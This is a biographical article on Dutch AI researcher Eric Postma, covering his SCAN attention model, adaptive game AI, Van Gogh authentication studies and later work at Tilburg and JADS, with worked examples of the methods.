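# Eric Postma: a career in artificial intelligence at Maastricht, Tilburg and JADS

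## Who is Eric Postma, and how did he come to study neural networks?

Eric Postma is a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who has worked on neural networks and visual perception since about 1990. He is a full professor of AI at Tilburg University and at the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science (JADS) in 's-Hertogenbosch. According to his JADS staff profile, he studies pattern recognition in humans and machines, mostly in tasks where the two compete, such as diagnosing disease from medical images or attributing paintings to artists.

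Pattern recognition means finding regularities in images, signals or other data and using them to classify new cases. One tool for it is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or "weight", of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and sends on an output that depends on the total. With three inputs the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is a fixed function, such as one that gives 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. The network usually learns its weights through training, which adjusts them example by example until most outputs are right.

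Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, where each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters across a whole image or signal, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of a photograph also responds to that edge anywhere else.

### From physics to psychology, and from Nijmegen to Leiden

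Postma described his student years in *Postma’s patterns*, a Tilburg University interview of 24 August 2020. He started in theoretical physics at Nijmegen. Einstein's popular book on relativity got him interested in perception, but Einstein wrote about observers at extremely high speeds, and Postma cared more about what people see in everyday life. He switched to psychology, then moved to the brand-new cognitive science programme and took a minor in computer science. He found the programme "a bit soft" and wanted the mathematics and computer science he needed to understand biologically inspired models of perception, namely neural networks.

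By Postma's account, researchers in Nijmegen overlooked neural networks and preferred models built from IF-THEN rules, so he went to Leiden to write his master's thesis on neural networks.

In a rule-based model, a person writes the knowledge down as rules, such as "IF the shape has one upright stroke AND a horizontal stroke across the top, THEN it is a T." Anyone can read such a rule and see why the program reached its answer. But the rule fails when a T leans over, has a gap in it, or touches the next letter, so the programmer has to add exceptions, and then exceptions to the exceptions. A neural network has no written rules about strokes. It is trained on a few thousand T's and other letters, and what it learns about telling them apart is spread over all its weights. It copes better with a sloppy T, but nobody can simply read off what it has learned.

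Lambert Schomaker, professor of AI at Groningen since 2001, describes the same divide in the field as a whole. He told Starreveld (2018), in *Interview met Lambert Schomaker*, that pattern recognition sped up in the 1980s through neural networks, Markov models and Bayesian methods, all essentially statistical, after logic-based methods had fallen short. So Postma chose the approach that was gaining ground, at least in pattern recognition. The detail about Nijmegen comes from Postma's own recollection some three decades later.

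### The doctorate and Jaap van den Herik

After Leiden, Postma took his doctorate in Maastricht, at the university then called Rijksuniversiteit Limburg. He received it on 22 September 1994 for a 183-page thesis, *SCAN: a neural model of covert attention* (1994). His adviser was Jaap van den Herik, according to *Eric Postma*, a page on the computer chess reference site Chessprogramming wiki. Their joint papers are consistent with this. One of them, *Autonomous attentional selection in SCAN* (Postma and van den Herik, 1991), already used the model's name three years before the thesis.

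Van den Herik trained as a mathematician before turning to computer science. According to Leiden University's *Jaap van den Herik*, he studied at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, received his doctorate at Delft in 1983, and was full professor of computer science at Maastricht from 1987 to 2008. From 1988 he also held a chair in computer science and law at Leiden. His interests ranged from chess programs to legal systems, and he supervised 93 doctoral researchers. Leiden University's *Interview with Jaap van den Herik by BNVKI* (2022) recounts that in 1981 he was one of the leading founders of the Dutch AI association, now the Benelux association BNVKI, which aimed to place AI prominently on the national research agenda. In 1991 he predicted that machines would one day replace judges, and in the 2022 interview he said this was some eighty years away. Postma followed him to Tilburg in 2008.

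### The problem SCAN set out to solve

Suppose a neural network has learned to recognise a T in the middle of an image, and the T then moves ten pixels to the left. The image looks much the same to a person, but the network's inputs are very different, and its trained weights now apply to the wrong pixels.

One solution is to build a separate recogniser for every position. In *Dynamic Gating in Vision*, Postma, van den Herik and Hudson (1992) dismissed that as unfeasible, because detailed analysis of a complex pattern takes too much computing power to duplicate everywhere. Convolutional networks avoid this problem by repeating only small filters that need little computing power. Postma and his co-authors instead kept a single recogniser and had the network carry the interesting part of the image to it.

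Postma and his two co-authors took their inspiration from covert attention, the selection of part of what is seen without moving the eyes. Psychologists often compare it to a spotlight, and the experiments the three reviewed fit the comparison fairly well. People detect a faint flash better when it appears close to something they are attending to, and the advantage fades with distance. The spotlight can widen, but the benefit at each point then shrinks. It can also move to a new place four to five times faster than the eyes can. Other groups' recordings of nerve cells provided some evidence from the brain. The cells' receptive fields (the patch of the visual field a cell responds to) shifted with attention, or just before an eye movement, though Postma and his co-authors called their reading of that evidence tentative.

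They also required every unit to work with local information and connect only to nearby units. They wanted a design that could scale up to something like human vision, and one that needs a central controller wired to everything becomes unmanageable as the image grows.

### How a region reaches the window

SCAN stands for Signal Channelling Attentional Network. *Dynamic Gating in Vision* describes its mechanism as the "dynamic-gating model", which is built from two older ideas.

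The first is the shifter circuit, which Charles Anderson and David Van Essen proposed in 1987. It is a stack of layers, each of which can shift the whole incoming row of values in one of a few directions. The row gets shorter on the way up until only a small output window is left. With k directions per layer and L layers, the circuit can bring a pattern of length i into the window from any of k^L starting positions in an input row of length i + k^L − 1. With two directions, each extra layer doubles the number of starting positions, so ten layers would cover 1,024.

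All the lines in one layer have to shift the same way, or the pattern breaks up. Anderson and Van Essen gave each layer a control module connected to every line in it. Postma and his co-authors had ruled out that kind of long-range wiring.

Their replacement was the gating lattice, which *Dynamic selection through gating lattices* (Postma, Van den Herik and Hudson, 1992) described as a parallel switch that selects one of several input patterns and passes it on under purely local control. Each line has a gate that is either open or closed, and each gate inhibits its close neighbours. For example, "shift" and "stay" gates might alternate in a single row. If each open gate pushes the gates on either side of it to close, the row settles into a pattern where every other gate is open. The open gates are then either all "shift" gates or all "stay" gates, without a central unit coordinating them.

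The gating lattice is a special case of the Ising lattice, a standard model of magnets in statistical mechanics. An Ising lattice is a grid of elements that each take one of two states, interact only with their neighbours and occasionally flip because of random heat. Order can still spread over long distances. In the gating lattice, the two states are open and closed. On a flat image the pattern is two-dimensional, and each open gate is surrounded by closed ones.

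The lattice settles by itself, but a localisation network determines which way it settles. This network is the second borrowed idea, which Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman had proposed in 1985. Neighbouring inputs compete in small groups, as in a knockout tournament, and the strongest in each group goes up to the next round until the highest value in the whole image reaches the top. Auxiliary units then trace the winner's path back down, layer by layer.

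In the combined model, those units hold a few gates of each lattice in place, and the neighbouring gates align with them. The shifter circuit had to be turned upside down for the two networks to fit together, because its largest shifts came first and the tournament's came last.

In this example with invented numbers, the row has eleven pixels and the window has room for four. For simplicity, each layer either leaves the row where it is or moves it left. The pattern 3 9 7 2 begins at the sixth pixel, so it has to move five places left, which is 1 + 4.

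| Stage | Choice | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 0 0 0 0 0 3 9 7 2 0 0 |
| Layer 1 | move 1 (not 0) | 0 0 0 0 3 9 7 2 0 0 |
| Layer 2 | move 0 (not 2) | 0 0 0 0 3 9 7 2 |
| Layer 3 | move 4 (not 0) | 3 9 7 2 |

Three two-way choices select one of eight starting positions, and the recogniser receives 3 9 7 2 in the same four slots wherever the pattern began. If half the gates in the last layer had stayed put while the others shifted, the window would have shown 3 9 0 0, which is why agreement within a layer matters. Turning the circuit upside down, so that the small shifts come first, increases the number of connecting lines in this example from 32 to 44.

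The model described so far always selects the brightest or most conspicuous spot, which makes it a poor model of someone looking for their keys on a messy table, who has an idea of what keys look like and searches accordingly. In the journal version, *SCAN: A Scalable Model of Attentional Selection* (1997), Postma, van den Herik and Hudson added a classifier that generates expectations. Their example was Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg's ART network, which learns categories and keeps a template of what a member of each should look like. The classifier receives the contents of the window, and the pattern it expects can then influence what enters the window next, along with the brightness of the image.

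### What the simulations found

*Dynamic Gating in Vision* tested only the first half of the task, finding the target. Postma and colleagues used a field of 16 by 16 inputs. The target had the value 1.0, and the other 255 inputs had random values between 0 and 0.9. They ran the network for 1,000 iterations and counted how often it settled on each position.

They varied the amount of noise inside the gates, which they had added on purpose. Many winner-take-all networks are slow to switch from an old winner when the image changes, and a gate that sometimes flips at random can respond faster. The network selected the target 609 times at low noise, 784 times at medium noise and 116 times at high noise. With little noise it tended to get stuck on a bright distractor, and with a lot of noise no choice lasted. Even the worst score is far above chance, since random picking would hit any given position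 about four times in 1,000.

It was a modest test. The brightest of 255 random distractors will usually come close to 0.9, so the target stood out by only about a tenth of the scale. But the target was a single bright pixel, and the task required no recognition.

The 1997 article went much further. In its simulations, SCAN attended to object patterns and identified them in a natural image of realistic size, using every stage from selection through shifting to classification. This is decent evidence that the design works as a computation and that local wiring is enough to run it. It is much weaker evidence that the brain works this way, a claim that rests on the shifting receptive fields other laboratories had recorded.

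Attention in SCAN works differently from attention in today's language models. SCAN opens and closes gates so that one connected patch of an image gets through with its layout intact, while a language model computes a weighted mixture of information from many positions in a text, with weights that depend on learned comparisons between them.

Researchers still study covert attention and still use gating in their models. In *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024) studied a network that learns covert attention through training, whereas Postma and his co-authors had designed SCAN's routing by hand. In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) built gating into a model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They wrote that the field still lacks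 a single model that unifies the different phenomena of attention.

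## What did he and his doctoral students research at Maastricht, and what came of it?

Postma stayed at Maastricht after his doctorate until 2008. The date of his first professorship is not in the record, but he was a professor by 11 December 2003, the date on the title page of Kocsis's Maastricht thesis *Learning search decisions* (2003), which lists "Prof. dr. E.O. Postma" among its assessors. By then he had expanded his research from models of attention to computer games, and he soon began studying paintings too.

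### Game opponents that learn between fights

In a computer role-playing game, the player's opponents usually follow a script, a list of rules that the program checks in order, such as "if my health is below 50%, try to heal myself". Long scripts have weaknesses, and a player who finds one can win every later fight with the same trick. Opponents that learn could fix these weaknesses, but publishers feared the opponents would learn to play badly once the game was on sale.

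*Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting* (2006), by Pieter Spronck, Ponsen, Ida Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Postma, presents a way to limit that risk. Spronck had finished a Maastricht thesis on adaptive game AI the year before. People write all the rules, and the program learns only which ones to use, so even a poorly chosen script consists mostly of sensible actions.

Each type of character has its own rulebase, and every rule has a weight. Before a fight, the program builds a new script by drawing rules at random, with each rule's chance of selection proportional to its weight. A fighter's script has five rules from a rulebase of 20, and a wizard's has ten from a rulebase of 50. Priorities set by hand determine the order of the rules in the script.

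After the fight, each character receives a fitness score F between 0 and 1. The team's result and the character's own survival count for 30% each, while the team's remaining health and the damage to the enemy count for 20% each. The break-even score is 0.3, which lies between what the best losers and the worst winners typically get. The rules that the character actually used then change as follows, rounded to whole numbers:

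- If F is 0.3 or more, each gains 100 × (F − 0.3) / 0.7.
- If F is below 0.3, each loses 70 × (0.3 − F) / 0.3.

The weights of all the other rules change in the opposite direction, so the total stays constant. Suppose a fighter has 20 rules that each start with a weight of 100, giving each a 5% chance in a single draw. The fighter uses four of them and scores 0.58. The weights of those four rise by 40 to 140, and those of the other sixteen fall by 10 to 90. Each of the four now has a 7% chance of being drawn, and each of the others has a 4.5% chance. After a bad defeat, the unused rules gain weight instead, so a losing team soon tries different rules.

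Spronck and colleagues tested this in a simulated game, with two fighters and two wizards on each side. One team learned and the other stuck to a tactic written in advance. They measured the "turning point", the first fight after which the learning team's ten-fight average stayed ahead of its opponent's for ten fights in a row. The lowest possible value is 10. These are the averages for four of the seven tactics:

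| Opponent's tactic | No learning | Dynamic scripting | Dynamic scripting with a head start | Monte Carlo control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | over 241 | 53 | 17 | 97 |
| Disabling | 15 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Defensive | over 134 | 24 | 10 | 55 |
| Consecutive | over 191 | 52 | 12 | 189 |

Monte Carlo control, a standard learning method, averages the results of each action in each situation. It did worst against the "consecutive" tactic of switching to a new plan after every loss, which is also the closest to how many people play. Its averages over many fights shift slowly, while dynamic scripting keeps learning at the same pace.

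The disabling tactic was so weak that learning hardly mattered. Against the stronger ones, fifty fights is a lot to ask of a player, and an unlucky early run could badly distort the program's learning. The slowest test took 480 fights. The version with a head start is more realistic because it gives higher initial weights to rules that have already done well, as a game studio presumably would. Some of the tactics surprised the researchers. In one, a wizard spent the first round summoning creatures and neglected its own defence. It usually died, but the creatures distracted the enemy while the other three attacked.

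Players also don't enjoy an opponent that always wins. The best of three remedies was "top culling", which excludes any rule whose weight is above a ceiling. The ceiling drops by 10% after the learning team wins and rises by 10% after it loses. Against a tactic modelled on a novice player, top culling cut the learning team's wins from 75 to 50 in 100 fights.

The method also worked in a commercial game, BioWare's *Neverwinter Nights*. The average turning point was 21 against the game's original opponents and 35 against an improved version. Every opponent in these experiments was a program, and Spronck and colleagues left tests with human players for later. The results therefore show that dynamic scripting adapts, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people enjoy playing against it.

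The quality of its rules limits how well dynamic scripting can perform. *Knowledge acquisition for adaptive game AI* (2007) addressed this problem in a real-time strategy game by using an evolutionary algorithm to discover new tactics. Dynamic scripting performed better with these tactics than with ones written by people, and best when a program also translated the new tactics into rules. Tilburg University's record of the 2006 article shows 210 Scopus citations.

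### Guessing the best chess move

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. If it finds a strong reply early, it can drop that line without examining the other replies, so the order in which it tries moves greatly affects its speed. In *The Neural MoveMap heuristic in chess* (2003), Kocsis, Uiterwijk, Postma and van den Herik used a neural network to set that order. The work had been presented in Edmonton in July 2002.

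Levente Kocsis's thesis, supervised by van den Herik, contains the fuller tests. The network receives 385 numbers: six for each of the 64 squares (one per type of piece) and one for the side to move. It has 4,096 outputs, one for every combination of a starting square and a destination, but the program computes only those for legal moves. Kocsis trained the most general version on 4.4 million positions from recorded games, using the move played in each position as the right answer.

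This network picked the played move about a third of the time without looking ahead. The chess program Crafty picked it 37 to 45% of the time after searching seven half-moves deep. But the network was little help in Crafty's own search. It reduced the number of positions searched by about 2% in shallow searches and 7.5% at eleven half-moves, but running it took 5 to 8% more time. Kocsis could reduce that extra time by switching the network off near the ends of the lines.

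In Lines of Action, a board game where programmers had much less human expertise to build on, Kocsis cut the number of positions by 22% and the time by 17%. One would expect this, since a learned guess should help most where nobody has already written down a good one.

### Learning where to look

Guido de Croon, one of Postma's doctoral students, also worked on visual attention. Unlike SCAN, which was designed by hand, his model adapted its eye movements to the task. De Croon defended his thesis, *Adaptive Active Vision*, on 26 June 2008. Postma and van den Herik were his promotores, the professors who formally supervise a doctorate at a Dutch university.

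De Croon's abstract in the BNVKI Newsletter (2008) describes a "gaze control model" that processes only a small sample of the scene at a time and then selects where to look next. Most earlier models of this kind were based on the assumption that the purpose of looking is to reduce uncertainty about some chosen part of the world. De Croon dropped this assumption and optimised the model only for success at the task. On a test with three-dimensional objects, it did as well as models based on the assumption.

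The next task was to tell men from women in photographs. The model had no memory, yet it outperformed a version that could not control its gaze. It moved its gaze to the more informative parts of the image and used the gaze's position as a kind of external memory. For instance, if a certain feature sends the gaze to the left, its position there records that the model has seen the feature.

The most interesting result came from a driving simulator, where the model steered a car while seeing the road through a small window. It used its gaze to find useful features and keep them in view, but it also looked away from things that would have disrupted its steering. By looking away, the network did not have to learn to ignore a distracting input. A designer who started from the usual assumption that eye movements gather information would have ruled out that strategy.

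De Croon also worked on detecting faces and cars in images. The usual method then was to check every position in an image. His model instead used each sample to estimate where the object might be and moved there next. It matched the leading methods of the day with far less computation, but it relied on the usual surroundings of faces and cars, so it could fail where those surroundings changed. The comparison predates deep learning and is of little use for judging today's detectors. By the time he defended his thesis, De Croon had moved to Delft University of Technology.

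Michael Capalbo, who defended his thesis a month earlier with Rainer Goebel and Postma as promotores, studied the brain itself. According to his abstract in the August 2008 BNVKI Newsletter, he used a computer to search for wiring diagrams of the visual system that fit both the known connections between areas and the order in which the areas respond. The standard picture was a hierarchy, from simple edges at the bottom to whole objects at the top. Capalbo's best-fitting diagrams instead had a single level, with structures below the cortex providing a shortcut to the areas that recognise objects. He then found signs of such connections in brain scans. This was a bold reading of indirect evidence, but it offered an explanation for why some "higher" areas respond before "lower" ones.

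### Do cleverer methods beat a simple one?

A greyscale photograph of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Dimensionality reduction replaces the list with a much shorter one while keeping similar items close together. The traditional method, principal components analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only those. Because PCA is linear, it can rotate and flatten the data but not straighten out curves in them.

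The standard example of where this fails is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions. Two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Isomap, a nonlinear method, can unroll the sheet because it links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures distance along those links.

By the 2000s there were many such methods, and van der Maaten, Postma and van den Herik (2009), in *Dimensionality Reduction*, compared twelve of them with PCA on five artificial and five real datasets. After each reduction, they classified every item by the label of its nearest neighbour and counted the errors. A selection of their results:

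| Data | Dimensions | No reduction | PCA | Isomap | Sammon mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 3 to 2 | 3.7% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 22.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 to 20 | 5.1% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Objects from 72 angles | 1,024 to 5 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 15.7% | 0.8% |
| Faces | 10,304 to 8 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 27.5% | 2.8% |
| Pedestrians | 648 to 15 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 13.4% | 49.0% |

Isomap unrolls the Swiss roll almost perfectly but does worse than PCA on all four of these real datasets. One known weakness is that a single wrong link between two layers of the roll, called a short circuit, makes distant points look close, and real data are messier than a clean spiral. The comparison also gave the newer methods an advantage, because Van der Maaten and his co-authors tried a range of settings for most of them and reported the best score, while PCA has no settings to tune.

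An earlier Maastricht version of the review by van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that nonlinear techniques "do not outperform the traditional PCA on real-world tasks". The 2009 version says only that success on artificial data does not necessarily carry over to such tasks. The results support this more careful wording, since Sammon mapping, a nonlinear method much older than the newer techniques, clearly beat PCA on objects and faces, though it performed very poorly on pedestrians.

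Laurens van der Maaten received his doctorate in June 2009 at Tilburg, where his supervisors had moved. The title page of his thesis, *Feature Extraction from Visual Data* (2009), lists Postma and van den Herik as promotores. Van der Maaten's best-known method from those years is t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Postma had no part in the t-SNE paper, which van der Maaten wrote with Geoffrey Hinton in 2008, according to the University of Toronto's *Dimensionality Reduction @ Toronto*.

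### The "rhythm" of Van Gogh's brushwork

Postma's research on paintings has lasted longest. In his 2020 interview with Tilburg University, he said the Van Gogh project began with a visit to the Van Gogh Museum. The experts there spoke of the "rhythm" of the brushwork but could not really explain what they meant, and he wanted an algorithm that could recognise the pattern.

He worked on this with Jan van der Lubbe of Delft University of Technology in a project called Authentic, which produced a conference paper on brushstroke analysis in 2005. The BNVKI Newsletter (2007) summarised a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, in which van der Lubbe showed that the latest version of their program clearly separated genuine masterpieces from fakes. The newsletter added that the work still needed human expertise, but gave no error rate. Distinguishing known fakes from genuine works is also much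 easier than judging whether a disputed painting is genuine.

Several studies followed, all listed in the online bibliography *Eric O. Postma*. A 2007 study analysed Van Gogh's use of complementary colours, such as blue next to orange. A 2009 study automatically extracted the direction of brushstrokes, which is at least part of what "rhythm" might mean. For *Image processing for artist identification* (2008), the Van Gogh Museum and the Kröller-Müller Museum gave research groups from several universities the same 101 high-resolution greyscale scans, so the groups could at last compare their methods properly.

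Van der Maaten and Postma also made a short film about their system. The system described each painting by its textons, small patches of texture that recur across the canvas, and used t-SNE to draw a map that placed paintings with similar texture close together. According to the August 2008 BNVKI Newsletter, the film won the award for most innovative video at that year's AAAI conference, a major AI meeting in Chicago. Marc Ponsen, who had co-authored work on dynamic scripting, collected the award, a replica Oscar, for them.

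In all this early work, researchers decided in advance what the computer should measure, a step that convolutional networks made unnecessary. In *Toward Discovery of the Artist's Style* (2015), Nanne van Noord, Ella Hendriks and Postma trained one to identify the artists of digitised works from the Rijksmuseum. It identified the correct artist for more than 70% of works not used in training. It could also indicate which regions of a picture looked typical of which artist, which is useful when two painters worked on the same painting.

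The most recent paper in this line of work is *Art authentication with vision transformers* (2024), which Postma wrote with Ludovica Schaerf and Carina Popovici. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then mixes information between patches using the kind of attention that language models use for words. This lets it relate distant parts of a picture in earlier layers than a convolutional network can. The study uses a version called Swin, which compares patches within small windows, then shifts the windows so that information spreads between them.

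Schaerf, Postma and Popovici trained convolutional and transformer networks to tell genuine Van Goghs from other paintings. When the other paintings included both imitations and works by painters with a similar style, the convolutional network did best overall. When they were all imitations, the transformer did better, with an accuracy above 85%. In a related paper from 2023, adding AI-generated images to the training data helped a network recognise forgeries made by people. The 2024 article is the latest work on paintings in Postma's bibliography, which runs into 2025.

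The 2024 result also shows why a high score does not authenticate a painting. Which network performed better depended on the comparison paintings, because each network learns to distinguish Van Gogh's work from the other paintings in its training set. Work by a skilful forger or an unknown pupil may resemble nothing in that set. The 2015 network had a more obvious form of this problem, since it could only attribute a painting to an artist it had been trained on. A network can also learn differences in photography or varnish that have nothing to do with the painter.

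Suppose owners send in 1,000 possible Van Goghs, of which 20 are real, and the classifier is right 85% of the time on both real and false ones. It accepts 17 of the real paintings, but also 147 of the 980 false ones, so only about one in ten of the accepted paintings is a Van Gogh. Somebody still has to examine the paint and canvas and trace each painting's ownership to find out which ones are real.

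## How did he move to Tilburg, and what has he done there and at JADS?

Postma moved to Tilburg with van den Herik in September 2008, and the news surprised nearly everyone they worked with. Maastricht's university weekly, *Observant*, put it on the front page on 22 May. Bos (2008) reported in *Koppel Maastrichtse hoogleraren begint in Tilburg nieuw centrum* ("Pair of Maastricht professors starts new centre in Tilburg") that the two were leaving the Maastricht ICT Competence Centre (MICC) to start their own research centre. The phrase above the headline, "very unusual transfer", came from Tilburg's university paper, *Univers*, which sounded triumphant.

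The plan grew out of an old friendship between van den Herik and Tilburg's rector, Van der Duyn Schouten, who had studied mathematics together at the Vrije Universiteit. When they met in autumn 2007, the rector explained what he wanted to do with the humanities at Tilburg, and both soon thought van den Herik could play a part. The new centre would belong to Tilburg's newly merged humanities faculty and receive several million euros over the following years. The rector denied any poaching, but said he looked for chances to strengthen his university.

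Most of the staff at MICC had not known that Postma and van den Herik were leaving. The two were the public face of its computer science, and colleagues saw their departure as a heavy loss. Some were not sorry to see them go, mainly van den Herik, who had played a prominent part in the department's many management crises. The dean, Louis Boon, sounded almost cheerful. He planned to replace the two professors with one, which would end MICC's financial problems and allow it to take up other research themes.

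*Univers* wrote that ten to twelve doctoral students might leave too, though Bos considered this far from settled. Universities earned a bonus for completed doctorates, and Boon expected Maastricht to keep the money because the contracts were with Maastricht. Van der Maaten, one of the students, took his degree at Tilburg the next year.

The reasons in Bos's article are van den Herik's and the two universities'. Bos did not quote Postma.

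### Vision and language at TiCC

The new centre was the Tilburg Centre for Creative Computing (TiCC), which later became the Tilburg center for Cognition and Communication and kept its abbreviation. Tilburg's press release appeared, slightly amended, in the June issue of the Belgium-Netherlands Association for Artificial Intelligence's *Newsletter* (2008). Van den Herik edited that page and left comment to readers because the story involved him.

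TiCC was to start on 1 September 2008 with van den Herik as its head. Postma would supervise one of its two lines of research, Vision, and Antal van den Bosch would supervise the other, Language. Van den Bosch, a former doctoral student of van den Herik and Postma, was already at Tilburg as professor of "Memory, Language and Meaning", according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable.

Much of the Maastricht research programme moved to Tilburg. The press release listed strong computer players for chess, Go and modern computer games, along with the digital analysis of paintings by Van Gogh and others. Tilburg already had research on automatic translation and dialogue. The three professors planned to combine the two lines of research in work on cultural heritage, where museums and archives have both pictures and texts to search. They also wanted to improve how people and computers interact,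 and to develop "serious games", which are meant to teach players something or change their behaviour.

TiCC's plans included entering international competitions in object recognition and text translation, producing at least as many software systems as doctoral theses, and hosting the computer Olympiad, in which programs play each other at a series of games. A conference on personal relationships between humans and robots, first held in Maastricht that June, was also to move to Tilburg for 2009.

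According to the newsletter, Postma and van den Herik were to give a joint farewell speech in Maastricht on 16 October 2008. Van den Bosch was due to give his inaugural address, *Het volgende woord* ("The next word"), in Tilburg on 10 October.

The Chessprogramming wiki lists Postma as an associate professor at Tilburg. That looks like a mistake, since he was already described in the press release as professor of Artificial Intelligence and had held the title of professor in Maastricht since at least 2003.

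### His posts and his teaching

Postma is still a full professor in Tilburg's School of Humanities and Digital Sciences. Tilburg's staff record lists him under "Computational Cognitive Science", while his JADS profile lists him under "Cognitive Science & AI". Tilburg University's *Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence* uses the second name in full and lists him as leader of the research group Deep Learning for Perception. Pieter Spronck, who developed dynamic scripting in Maastricht, leads the group on interaction between people and technology. It is unclear from these pages whether "Computational Cognitive Science" is a new name for the department or a unit within it.

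The department's mix of subjects fits Postma's training in psychology and neural networks. According to ict-research.nl's *AI research at Tilburg University* (2022), the department concentrates on AI in which the user plays an active role or the data come from people. New members most often say they were attracted by the combination of AI and cognitive science.

His other employer, JADS, is a partnership of Tilburg University, Eindhoven University of Technology, the city of 's-Hertogenbosch and the province of North Brabant. Emile Aarts, who became Tilburg's rector in 2015, recalled in Tilburg University's *Emile Aarts* (2023) that closer collaboration between the two universities was one of the main aims at the time. Postma was working at JADS by August 2020, but his start date is not in the record. He belongs to its Data Analytics Unit.

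The Tilburg department teaches a bachelor's and a master's programme in Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence, and programmes in Data Science and Society. Bachelor's students take two introductory AI courses. In their third year they take specialised courses such as machine learning and advanced programming, and complete a minor and a thesis, according to Tilburg University's *Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence BSc*. For the two-year master's programme, Study in NL's *Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence* lists advanced deep learning, Bayesian modelling and deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Students examine reasoning, perception and communication in people and machines.

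Postma has supervised many bachelor's, master's and doctoral theses, according to his JADS profile. In his 2020 interview with Tilburg University, he said he would rather spend his time creating opportunities for young researchers than on fruitless meetings or the grandiose plans of "gung-ho managers".

### Finding planets in starlight

In the same interview, Postma described a project with Koko Visser and Bas Bosma on exoplanets, planets that orbit stars other than the Sun. NASA's Kepler and TESS satellites recorded the brightness of many stars over time, and anyone can download the resulting "light curves". A small dip in brightness may mean that a planet has passed in front of its star, an event called a transit. People are good at spotting such dips, and the three wanted to find out whether AI could too.

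A planet of radius r covers an area of πr² on a star whose disc has an area of πR², so the star's light dips by a fraction (r/R)². If the planet has a tenth of the star's radius, the dip is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. This assumes the star is equally bright all over, which is close enough for an estimate.

| Planet and star | r/R | Dip in brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and the Sun | about 0.10 | about 1% |
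| Neptune and the Sun | about 0.035 | about 0.13% |
| Earth and the Sun | about 0.009 | about 0.008% |
| Earth and a star a fifth as wide as the Sun | about 0.046 | about 0.2% |

In good data, a Jupiter-sized planet passing in front of a star like the Sun is easy to see. An Earth-sized planet produces a dip in brightness more than a hundred times shallower, which the star's own flickering and instrument noise can easily hide.

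A planet's transits repeat on a regular schedule, so an astronomer can average them to reduce noise. Suppose a dip is 0.02% deep and the noise in each transit is 0.03%. The astronomer can learn very little from one transit. But if the planet orbits every ten days, ninety days of data contain nine transits. Cutting the light curve into ten-day pieces and averaging them reduces random noise by a factor of √9, or 3, to 0.01%, which is half the depth of the dip. A planet like Earth, with a one-year orbit, has far fewer transits to average.

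A convolutional network suits this kind of data because a filter that has learned the shape of a dip responds to it in any week of the recording.

A dip in a star's light can have causes other than a planet. For example, two stars that orbit each other may lose half their combined light when one hides the other. If they lie far behind a brighter star and supply only 2% of the light the telescope collects from that spot, the total falls by 1%, the same dip that a planet with a tenth of the bright star's radius would cause. The shape of the dip sometimes reveals the pair. Otherwise astronomers need other observations, such as a measurement of how much the star wobbles as a planet pulls on it. A network that flags dips can shorten the list of stars to check, but it cannot confirm that a dip comes from a planet.

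### Measuring children from photographs

Postma told Tilburg University that he enjoyed the exoplanet work but had come to spend more time on socially useful problems. He was working with Hezha Mohammedkhan and Hein Fleuren of Tilburg's economics school, and with the aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, on a program to detect malnutrition in children. The program was meant to need only a few photographs, so that help could arrive in time.

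A health worker can already screen a child for acute malnutrition with a tape measure. In children from six months to five years old, an upper arm less than 115 millimetres around is a standard sign of a severe case, and 115 to 125 millimetres indicates a moderate one. That 10-millimetre range in circumference is only about 3 millimetres in the width of the arm (10 divided by π). A program that estimated arm size from a photograph would have to be at least that precise, even though the child may be moving or wearing sleeves.

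Scale is a second difficulty. A child 80 centimetres tall who stands 2 metres from the camera appears as tall in the picture as a child of 100 centimetres at 2.5 metres. More photographs from the same unknown distance don't solve this. The program needs something of known size in the picture, a camera that measures depth, or clues from the body's proportions. Proportions can show that a child is thin, but they are a less direct guide to whether the child is too short for its age, a sign of long-term malnutrition.

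Privacy is also a problem, because the pictures that show a child's build most clearly are the most sensitive to collect and store. Postma said this called for creative solutions. The training data pose a related problem, because someone has to measure many children by hand before a network can learn to estimate the same measurements from pictures. If those children come mainly from one region, good results there are weak evidence that the network will work for children elsewhere.

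Postma worked on two more projects through JADS. One, with WWF, Deloitte and Utrecht University, developed algorithms to detect deforestation. The other, with Colin van Lieshout and The Ocean Cleanup, traced plastic in rivers. He said he prioritized such work over commercial uses of AI.

### A laboratory with a telephone company

One of Postma's main roles at JADS is scientific director of the KPN Responsible AI Lab, which JADS runs with the Dutch telecommunications firm KPN. The lab belongs to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, a national network of laboratories shared by universities, companies and government. When JADS announced the lab, it planned for six doctoral students over five years. Their subjects included the legal and technical sides of transparency, ways to build privacy into data systems from the start, and personalised offers to customers.

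One of the planned methods was "responsible uplift modelling". An uplift model predicts how much an action, such as a phone call, would change a customer's chance of renewing a contract, whereas an ordinary model might predict only who will renew. Suppose customer A has a 60% chance of renewing without a call and 62% with one, while B's chance goes from 30% to 45%. A is more likely to renew, but the company should call B because the call makes a bigger difference. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the call, so the company has to compare similar groups of customers who did and didn't get one, ideally chosen at random.

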